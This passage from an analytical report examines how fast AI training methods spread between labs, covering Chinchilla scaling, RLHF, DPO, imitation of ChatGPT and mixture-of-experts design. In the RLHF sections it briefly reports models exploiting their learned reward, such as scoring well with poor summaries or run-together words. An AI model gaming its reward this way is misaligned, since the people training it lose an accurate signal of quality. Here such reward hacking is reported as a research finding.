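- **Would stricter secrecy last longer?** Methods have spread from companies that guarded them loosely. Even Sernau called secrecy pointless only until Google stemmed the loss of its senior researchers, which leaves open what a laboratory that kept its people could achieve.

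## How fast published methods spread

The baseline for judging secrecy is how long a freely published method takes to reach a rival's model. If that takes a year, a developer that kept a similar method secret for a year may have gained very little.

The best-documented case is compute-optimal scaling, a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. DeepMind published it in March 2022 in a paper usually called the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced.

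### Larger models or more text

For each token of training text, a network makes a prediction and then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, or

*C ≈ 6ND*

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With *C* fixed, a developer can double the size of the model only by halving the amount of text.

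*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the first influential answer to how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Most of the team, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that prediction error fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. They concluded that the best model size grows as *C^0.73* and the best amount of text as *C^0.27*, where *C* is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times as large and train it on slightly less than twice as much text.

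This law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). By early 2022 most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion and trained on only about half a token per parameter.

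### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of compute.
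2. They set nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the error traces a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a formula to all the results, *L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*.

In the formula, *L* is the prediction error and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, the third shrinks as the data grows, and the exponents *α* and *β* determine how quickly. The three approaches gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of model size with compute, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each roughly tripling with ten times the compute.

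Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with the compute budget DeepMind had used for Gopher. They calculated that the best model for that budget would have between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained one at the upper end of the range.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
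| Operations, by *6ND* | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The *6ND* formula is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal, at about 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most of BIG-bench, another collection of tests, falling behind on only four of 62 tasks. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and had only these two runs at full scale. But Chinchilla did much better with a quarter of the parameters, which also made it much cheaper to run.

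In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that following DeepMind's law cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3 about threefold. That is roughly a year's progress in methods at the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. The law's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter, fits in one line. Few published results are more like the short, valuable secrets that Amodei described.

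### Who used the rule, and when

Meta followed DeepMind within a year. Its largest first-generation LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter. The LLaMA weights leaked in early March 2023, a little over 11 months after DeepMind's paper. Porian and colleagues count Meta's first two Llama generations among the work that confirmed the advantage of DeepMind's scaling law over OpenAI's.

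Other developers repeated the measurements instead of copying the number. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 replication by Google researchers and a 2024 study by DeepSeek. DeepSeek also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly together, but that the best ratio depends on the data, with fewer tokens needed per parameter when the text is better.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists developers that have used DeepMind's second method for estimating scaling laws, including Amazon in a 2023 paper, Meta and DeepSeek in 2024, and Microsoft in 2025. These are the latest possible dates of adoption, so Microsoft, for example, may have started using the method before 2025.

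Some rivals may not have needed DeepMind's paper. As Buck reported, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the law before DeepMind published it. It's unclear from his remark how much earlier they knew, or whether they had worked it out or heard about it. They probably had enough compute to work it out. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that DeepMind's experiments took about 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of Gopher's training run. OpenAI wasn't following such a rule in 2020, since it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. GPT-4's ratio might show whether it was by 2023, but OpenAI kept the model's token and parameter counts secret. If OpenAI and Anthropic already had the result, the 11 months are evidence about Meta, but not much evidence about DeepMind's closest competitors.

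Developers soon abandoned the 20-to-1 ratio for most of their models. The ratio gives the lowest error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio calls for, because small models are cheap to run. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the recommended amount, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion, more than ten times the recommended amount. Czech and colleagues say that developers still often train their very largest models close to the optimum. The technique for finding the ratio has stayed in use longer than the ratio itself.

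### Mistakes that spread with the papers

OpenAI's scaling law was the standard guide for 26 months, and its error led users to waste a great deal of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the law was wrong mainly because OpenAI had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, however short.

Porian and colleagues checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced OpenAI's result, with an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, and then removed possible causes one at a time. Counting the computation in the network's final layer, which OpenAI had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. OpenAI's warmup had been so long that the smaller models spent most of their useful training time in it. Matching the rest of the learning-rate schedule to each run, as DeepMind had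 suggested, made little difference (0.57). Setting the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting separately for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50, even with a constant learning rate after warmup.

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake, and nobody published a correction for two years. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI wanted to check the paper's third approach but didn't have the underlying data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in one of its charts. They found that DeepMind's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two approaches and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published margin of error was also so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting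 program had stopped too early. With that corrected, the third approach also gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

Other checks have also supported the ratio. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that readers could work out the sizes of DeepMind's models in three ways, with results up to 15.2% apart. All three sets of sizes led to a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Much larger errors in the sizes could change the ratio, particularly if they affected small and large models differently.

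Applying the technique to a new model is harder than remembering the ratio. Czech and colleagues applied DeepMind's second approach to Meta's published Llama 3 data and found that it overestimated the number of tokens needed for the largest model by about 60%. They estimate that this error would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

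Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a more serious problem with forecasts based on the third approach. In four published sets of training results, they looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure chose. When they extended these curves to much larger training runs, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this difference came from poor fitting, which better software can fix. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

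A rival could therefore copy the ratio in an afternoon, but to use the technique well it had to run its own experiments and judge which results to trust. A developer that privately noticed one of these mistakes would have had an advantage over everyone who followed the paper, even though the method was public.

### Other people's ideas in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Compute-optimal scaling is only one method, and an unusually famous one. Barnett, who also co-wrote the case for an international halt to frontier development, compiled a wider sample from the technical papers for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. Llama 3 used 24 and DeepSeek-V3 used 17, with five in common.

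One of the five is rotary position encoding, which researchers at a Chinese company introduced in 2021. It marks a token's position by rotating the numbers that represent the token through an angle that depends on that position. American academics published FlashAttention, which is on the Llama 3 list, in May 2022. It gets the same result as ordinary attention but works in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving data.

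Five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations were DeepSeek's own. Three of them were a design for splitting a network into many small experts (January 2024), multi-head latent attention (May 2024) and a way of spreading work evenly among the experts (August 2024). The other two extended outside ideas. DeepSeek tested an OpenAI technique for training models to fill in missing text, and it made its own version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. Researchers at Meta had published an earlier version in April 2024.

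Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organizations, so his list probably overstates the Chinese share. It also covers only pretraining and leaves out closed models. An idea that reached Meta or DeepSeek through a new employee or a conversation might not appear in their citations. The catalogue is good evidence that these companies relied heavily on public research, but it doesn't show how much they learned privately.

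Barnett mainly studied how much compute the innovations took to develop. A quarter of them needed a negligible amount, and researchers could have developed about half of them without ever using more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He counted only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests at full scale. Still, many groups could have had enough compute to discover these methods, which makes independent discovery more plausible.

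### What closed developers use

Closed developers can use all of these methods without telling anyone. The clearest evidence of what one of them has adopted is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone who downloads them can see that they use rotary position encoding and mixture-of-experts layers, neither of which came from OpenAI. They also use grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that Google researchers published in May 2023, and RMSNorm, a simplified way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, which academics published in 2019.

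The release date gives only an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to adopt these methods. Grouped-query attention was published 27 months before the August 2025 release, but OpenAI could have been using it for two years by then. As with other open-weight models, the files also don't show the training data or the optimizer.

The gpt-oss models also may not resemble the ones OpenAI sells. A company that wants to protect its secrets has good reason to build an open-weight model from methods that are already public. The gpt-oss models don't use DeepSeek's latent attention, for example, but we can't tell from that whether OpenAI's closed models do.

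Optimizers are even harder to trace. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, and several collaborators published one called Muon in late 2024. It adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, balancing the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a modified version of Muon, together with DeepSeek's latent attention, to train its open-weight model Kimi K2. The public knows this because Moonshot described its training, but a closed developer's customers would have had no way to tell whether it had used Muon.

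### The delay when nothing is hidden

The open models allow a rough estimate of the normal delay. The table covers compute-optimal scaling and four more recent methods from Barnett's catalogue. It leaves out methods the same developer had already used in an earlier model, since measuring the delay to a later release would exaggerate it.

| Method | Published | Rival's model | Months, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
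| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
| Splitting very long texts across many chips | October 2023 | Llama 3, July 2024 | 10 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | March 2022 | LLaMA, March 2023 | 11 |
| Scheduling that keeps chips from sitting idle between steps | November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 13 |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | October 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 14 |

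The figures count the time until the rival released its model or paper, or until the leak in LLaMA's case, so they include training time. Both companies probably had the methods working months earlier. DeepSeek also modified some of these ideas considerably. The times for GPT-3 were similar, although rivals had to build an entire model. DeepMind had trained a better model after seven months, and Meta published its copy after 23.

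Annealing, which here means finishing a training run on especially good data, is one case that looks faster. Meta's Llama 3 paper came out only about two months after the academic study that Barnett lists for the method, which is less time than Epoch AI allows for a training run. Meta could have added the step at the end of a run already under way, or it could have been doing something similar before the study appeared, and a citation doesn't show which.

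About a year is a reasonable baseline for a developer that has the chips and wants the method, but the sample probably makes adoption look quicker than it is. It leaves out methods that DeepSeek or Meta never adopted, or adopted only after the models in the sample were released. For example, the longest delay that a model released in December 2024 can show for a method published in October 2023 is 14 months.

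Publication doesn't always give rivals everything they need, such as the code. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 94 conference papers that introduced new models. About 81% of the purely academic teams released their code, and the paper estimates that purely industrial teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release theirs.

For poorer developers, the delay can be much longer. Cottier estimated in 2022 that a group with about $10 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 with roughly four people. Together, they would need two years' full-time experience training language models with at least a billion parameters. A group with only $2 million would have little room for mistakes and would need the kind of staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. He found that open-source software for large training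 runs had sped up the spread of such models, but less than donated compute and publicity about GPT-3 had.

A delay of about a year is therefore not enough to show that secrecy held a rival back. If a well-funded rival reproduces a hidden method 15 months after the originator first used it, publication on the first day might have saved the rival only a few months, and the baseline is too rough to measure an effect that small. A gap of several years would be much better evidence, especially if the rival was trying to find the method and succeeded soon after someone published it. A gap of a few months after a product's release suggests that secrecy did little to slow rivals after that point, but the originator may already have had the method to itself for a year or more.

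## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, had been public for more than five years when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had published the main steps, along with code and data for its early experiments. Working from the same papers, some rivals had a similar assistant within months, while others took two years.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

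RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train machines on tasks that people can recognize as done well but can't easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to do whatever the network scored highly. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

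OpenAI tried the method on short pieces of writing in 2019 and on summaries in 2020, then on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the resulting models InstructGPT. They trained them in three stages:

1. **Supervised examples.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind.
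2. **A reward model.** The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second, smaller model learned from these rankings to give any answer a score, called its reward.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits how much the model can change in one update.

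The reward model converts the gap between two scores into a probability,

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)*

where *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and *P* is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. Suppose A scores 3.5 and B scores 2.0. The gap is 1.5, *e^−1.5* is about 0.22, and *P* is 1/1.22, or 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, which Christiano and colleagues use as a comparison.

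During training, the loss for each pair is *−ln P*, where *P* is now the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, which the model had given only an 18% chance. Training lowers the average loss, so confident mistakes change the scores most. Ranking answers is an efficient way to collect this data, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

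The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained hard against it can find answers that score well but that people dislike. The third stage therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first:

*R = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)*

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *p_new* is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and *p_old* is its probability under the first-stage model. The constant *β* sets how strong the penalty is. If *β* is 0.05, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.23 points. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse on several standard tests.

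The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Anyone who read the paper in March 2022 could see that human feedback had improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size had.

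### Companies that could pay for it

Anthropic published its preference data in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and both Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were available by May 2023. Six months is hardly long enough to develop such an assistant from scratch.

Both companies already had researchers with experience of the method. Anthropic's Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper while at OpenAI, and Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT, had moved to Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out. Half of the 2017 team worked at Google's DeepMind. Claude and Bard are therefore poor evidence of what a rival can do with a paper alone.

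Meta is a better test of how quickly the method spread. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, 16 months after the InstructGPT paper and eight months after ChatGPT. The paper said that open models already matched GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but that none was a suitable substitute for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. It attributed the difference to heavy fine-tuning to human preferences, which was expensive and "often not transparent or easily reproducible".

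Meta spent several months on this step. *IterAlign* (2024) reports that Meta used more than a million human annotations to train Llama 2-Chat. Meta kept collecting comparisons as the model improved, because a reward model trained on an older model's answers becomes unreliable when the new answers look different. Christiano and colleagues had reported in 2017 that fresh feedback stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

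Meta's human raters judged Llama 2-Chat on par with some closed models. On standard tests, the largest Llama 2 model before fine-tuning was close to GPT-3.5 in general knowledge (68.9% against 70.0%) and school mathematics (56.8% against 57.1%), but far behind in programming (29.9% against 48.1%). Meta had reproduced the method, but whether it had matched ChatGPT depended on the task.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

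Groups without Meta's budget had found what looked like a shortcut, which was to train on the output of OpenAI's models. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Vicuna, released later that month, was trained on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. Neither project collected human preferences or used reinforcement learning. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, and claims like this encouraged the belief that OpenAI's advantage would soon disappear.

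Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that belief by building such copies at Berkeley. They started from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA (1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters) and trained them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

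However, the copies did no better than the original LLaMA on any of the study's tests with right and wrong answers, including those for programming, and training on more conversations didn't help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, and the best-trained copy did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt both used lists at a similar rate, 83%, so the copy was about as consistent with ChatGPT as ChatGPT was with itself. The copy was also as likely as ChatGPT to sound authoritative. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the copy's errors.

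Imitation worked much better for a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. They concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would require either an enormous amount of such data or a better pretrained model. But if two companies had equally good pretrained models, one could easily copy the other's style of answering without paying anyone to label data.

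The study covers only simple imitation by small models, and not, for example, reinforcement learning with ChatGPT judging the answers. Developers later tried distillation on a much larger scale. But the study still shows why a chatbot that impressed users in March 2023 wasn't a reproduction of ChatGPT.

### What the papers left out

Other groups tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning itself. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 experiments. Hugging Face had the original code, but part of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupted. The code also ran only on servers with eight Nvidia chips of a particular type and memory size.

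The strangest problem came from a difference in software. OpenAI had trained its neural networks with a library called TensorFlow, while Hugging Face used the newer PyTorch. Both include an optimizer called Adam, but they handle a tiny constant in its formula differently, so PyTorch's version makes larger changes early in training. After two rounds of updates, it had made one token 1.8 times as likely as before, whereas no token in OpenAI's run had become more than 1.2 times as likely. PPO's limit on such changes took effect 4.4 times as often in the PyTorch run.

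The difference did little harm to a small model but more to a larger one. Once Hugging Face copied TensorFlow's arithmetic, its results closely followed OpenAI's. A team that followed the published description exactly could have run into this problem without knowing where to look for the cause. OpenAI may not have known about it either, since its own software didn't cause it.

Hugging Face didn't try to reproduce the summarization results, because it found the training slow and brittle. One run took almost four days, which costs about $3,000 at the server's rental price. The model also learned to produce poor summaries that earned high rewards.

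Five months later, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) succeeded in reproducing OpenAI's 2020 summarization work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They call their study the first open reproduction of how those results improve with model size, and list more than 20 details that anyone repeating the work needs to get right.

One implementation detail concerns the special token that marks the end of a text. Programmers commonly use the same token to fill empty space in a batch of training examples. The software then ignores the token during training, even where it marks a real ending, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It has to be off for PPO, because otherwise the same answer gets a different probability each time and PPO can't measure how much the model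 has changed.

Huang and colleagues had to guess some of OpenAI's procedure. The 2020 paper describes a million training episodes, but the dataset contains only 116,722 examples, so they assumed OpenAI had used each one several times. They also found an error in the paper's formula for the reward model's starting values, and could correct it only because OpenAI had published the code.

Even then, some runs failed. Two of the smallest models earned higher rewards by running all the words of a summary together without spaces. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best large model. The two larger models also beat the one OpenAI had released, though this is a fairly easy test because they had at least twice as many parameters.

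More than three years passed between OpenAI's summarization paper and this reproduction, but working out the details probably took less time. Outside interest in RLHF grew mainly after ChatGPT, and other researchers were studying the same difficulties by the summer of 2023. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) introduced a more stable variant of PPO called PPO-max. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), that paper attributed PPO's success to its limits on how much the model can change.

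According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, know-how is hard to contain because it is scattered. This also makes it hard to collect. Hugging Face had the paper and the code but still had to experiment to find out which details mattered.

### A way around reinforcement learning

In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* described a way to skip the third stage. PPO usually needs three or four models in memory at once, and the language model must keep generating new answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the language model, a fixed copy of it and a set of human choices.

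*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward model, the ideal result of the third stage is already known in mathematical form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to *p_old × e^(r/β)*. Rearranging this gives the reward as

*r = β ln(p_new / p_old) + c*

where *c* depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt have the same *c*, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts the remaining gap into the reward model's formula for *P* and trains the language model directly to reduce *−ln P*. Raising the probability of the answer people chose, relative to the starting model, lowers the loss, and so does reducing the probability of the one they rejected.

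Developers adopted direct preference optimization (DPO) quickly. Zephyr, a small open model, and Tülu 2, a larger one, both used it before the end of 2023, at most seven months after the DPO paper came out. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B used it too. Developers typically take about a year to adopt published pretraining methods, but for DPO they only had to fine-tune an existing model.

DPO is simpler, but when Huang and colleagues trained DPO versions of their models, the rewards implied by its formula predicted people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model did, at all three model sizes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an April 2026 review, still describes PPO as an important baseline in open training pipelines, despite its expense.

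Open developers remained behind even with an easier algorithm. *Tulu 3* (2024) says that Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well in some chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Most developers of successful models had disclosed little about their post-training data, code or methods. Tülu 3 came from Lambert's employer, the Allen Institute for AI, which released the whole recipe and described what hadn't worked.

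*Tulu 3* claims to close the gap between open and closed post-training recipes. It attributes this to careful data selection, thorough evaluation, new methods, and better infrastructure. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tulu 3, was still publishing its data and code in early 2026. By then, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had become an important part of post-training.

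### Ideas, data and know-how

The delay depends on who is counted as a successful rival. The table measures it in months from the InstructGPT paper and from ChatGPT.

| Event | Date | From the paper (March 2022) | From ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and Vicuna, trained on OpenAI models' answers | March 2023 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude and Bard both available | By May 2023 | At most 14 | At most 6 |
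| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| Open models match GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's composite score | July 2024 | 28 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | 32 | 24 |

The delay between ChatGPT and a rival model of comparable quality was therefore eight months according to Meta's raters and 20 months according to SemiAnalysis's composite score. The longer figure reflects pretraining as well as RLHF. Alpaca and Vicuna don't count as reproductions because their developers didn't use RLHF.

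The idea spread quickly, but companies were slow to see its value. Meta spent several months on Llama 2-Chat and released it eight months after ChatGPT, so it could easily have started after ChatGPT came out. Meta didn't say when it started, but a late start followed by quick work would match how Google and DeepMind had reacted to GPT-3.

Preference data took longer to obtain, partly because suitable examples weren't publicly available. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to mark, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. OpenAI already had customers, so it knew that such tasks made up only about 18% of what they asked for, while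 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

A rich company could buy similar data. OpenAI's 33,000 ranked prompts contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, so Meta's collection of a million annotations may not have been much larger. University researchers could not afford data on this scale, which is one reason Anthropic's public data became so widely used. Huang and colleagues list it among the most popular benchmarks for RLHF.

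Know-how mattered most to groups that had no one with experience of reinforcement learning on language models. Without it, they lost months to failed runs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) let them avoid much of this difficulty from mid-2023, but they were still behind more than a year later. This suggests that data, evaluation and the quality of the pretrained model were limiting them more than the algorithm was.

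OpenAI probably would not have gained much time over its closest competitors by withholding the InstructGPT paper, because Anthropic and DeepMind already employed people who had helped invent the method. Meta and the developers of open models would have lost more, since they learned from the paper how many examples to collect and which steps had worked. But they would still have seen from ChatGPT that the method was worth pursuing, and OpenAI had published its summarization work two years earlier.

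## Mixture-of-experts models

OpenAI had published the main steps of RLHF years before ChatGPT, but with GPT-4 it withheld even the basic design of the network. Within a few months, many outsiders believed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that Google had been describing in papers since 2017. If they were right, OpenAI was keeping secret only its choice of a published design.

### How the router works

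Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time and holds most of the parameters. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in most or all of its layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

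The router calculates a score *s_i* for each expert *i* from the numbers that represent the token. It turns the scores into probabilities,

*p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N))*

where *N* is the number of experts, and keeps only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is

*y = Σ g_i E_i(x)*

summed over the chosen experts. Here *x* is the token's representation, *E_i(x)* is what expert *i* makes of it, and *g_i* is the expert's probability, rescaled so that the chosen experts' weights add up to 1. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. Their probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The first two experts process the token, with weights of 73% and 27%, and the others do no work on it.

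In the standard design, the experts and the router are trained together. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the way they divide the work is often hard to describe. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the news site Semafor in 2023 that one expert might be good at prepositions and another at wildlife, but admitted that he was oversimplifying.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, of which a router picks eight for each token, plus one expert that processes every token. At six operations per active parameter, training takes about 222 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would need about 4 trillion, 18 times as many.

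The design doesn't save memory in the same way. Any of the experts may be used for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be loaded in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A mixture-of-experts model is also usually weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, though stronger than a dense model that costs as much to train or run.

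### Keeping the experts busy

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, improves, and so receives still more, while others barely learn. This also wastes hardware, because developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and most of the chips may sit idle until the one with the busiest expert finishes.

Google's 2017 design added random noise to the scores, which gave neglected experts an occasional turn, and penalized uneven use. A later Google model, the Switch Transformer, used a simpler penalty,

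*α N (f_1 P_1 + … + f_N P_N)*

where *f_i* is the share of tokens that went to expert *i*, *P_i* is the average probability the router gave it, and *α* is a small constant. With eight experts in equal use, the penalty is *α*. If the router sends every token to the same expert with complete confidence, the penalty is eight times as large.

Google also limited how many tokens each expert could take from a batch. Tokens above the limit skipped the expert, which kept the chips synchronized but left some tokens only partly processed.

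A strong penalty can harm the model because it sometimes pushes tokens toward experts less suited to them. In August 2024, DeepSeek published a method that adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. During training, the number rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many. The number affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights applied to those experts' outputs still come from the original scores. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on this method, with a very small penalty as a safeguard.

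### Google's papers

Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991, according to *Mixture of Experts*, an online primer. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern version in January 2017 in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, which described models of up to 137 billion parameters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite that paper as an example of a pretraining insight that can improve a model's quality for a given amount of computation.

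Google then applied the method to transformers. GShard, a translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters. The Switch Transformer followed in January 2021. It had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and sent each token to a single expert. In December 2021 Google described GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters. GLaM did better than GPT-3 on average across language tasks, and Google said training it took a third as much energy.

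Other companies could already build such models. Meta published a mixture-of-experts language model with 1.1 trillion parameters in the same month as GLaM. But GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's own PaLM were all dense, and no widely used chatbot had shown that mixture-of-experts models were worth the extra effort.

### What outsiders learned about GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The contributors named in its technical report include Liam Fedus and Barret Zoph, two of the three people who wrote the Switch Transformer paper. OpenAI credits them with work on post-training, so we can't infer from their involvement how it designed the network. But by the time GPT-4 came out, the company employed people who had built mixture-of-experts models.

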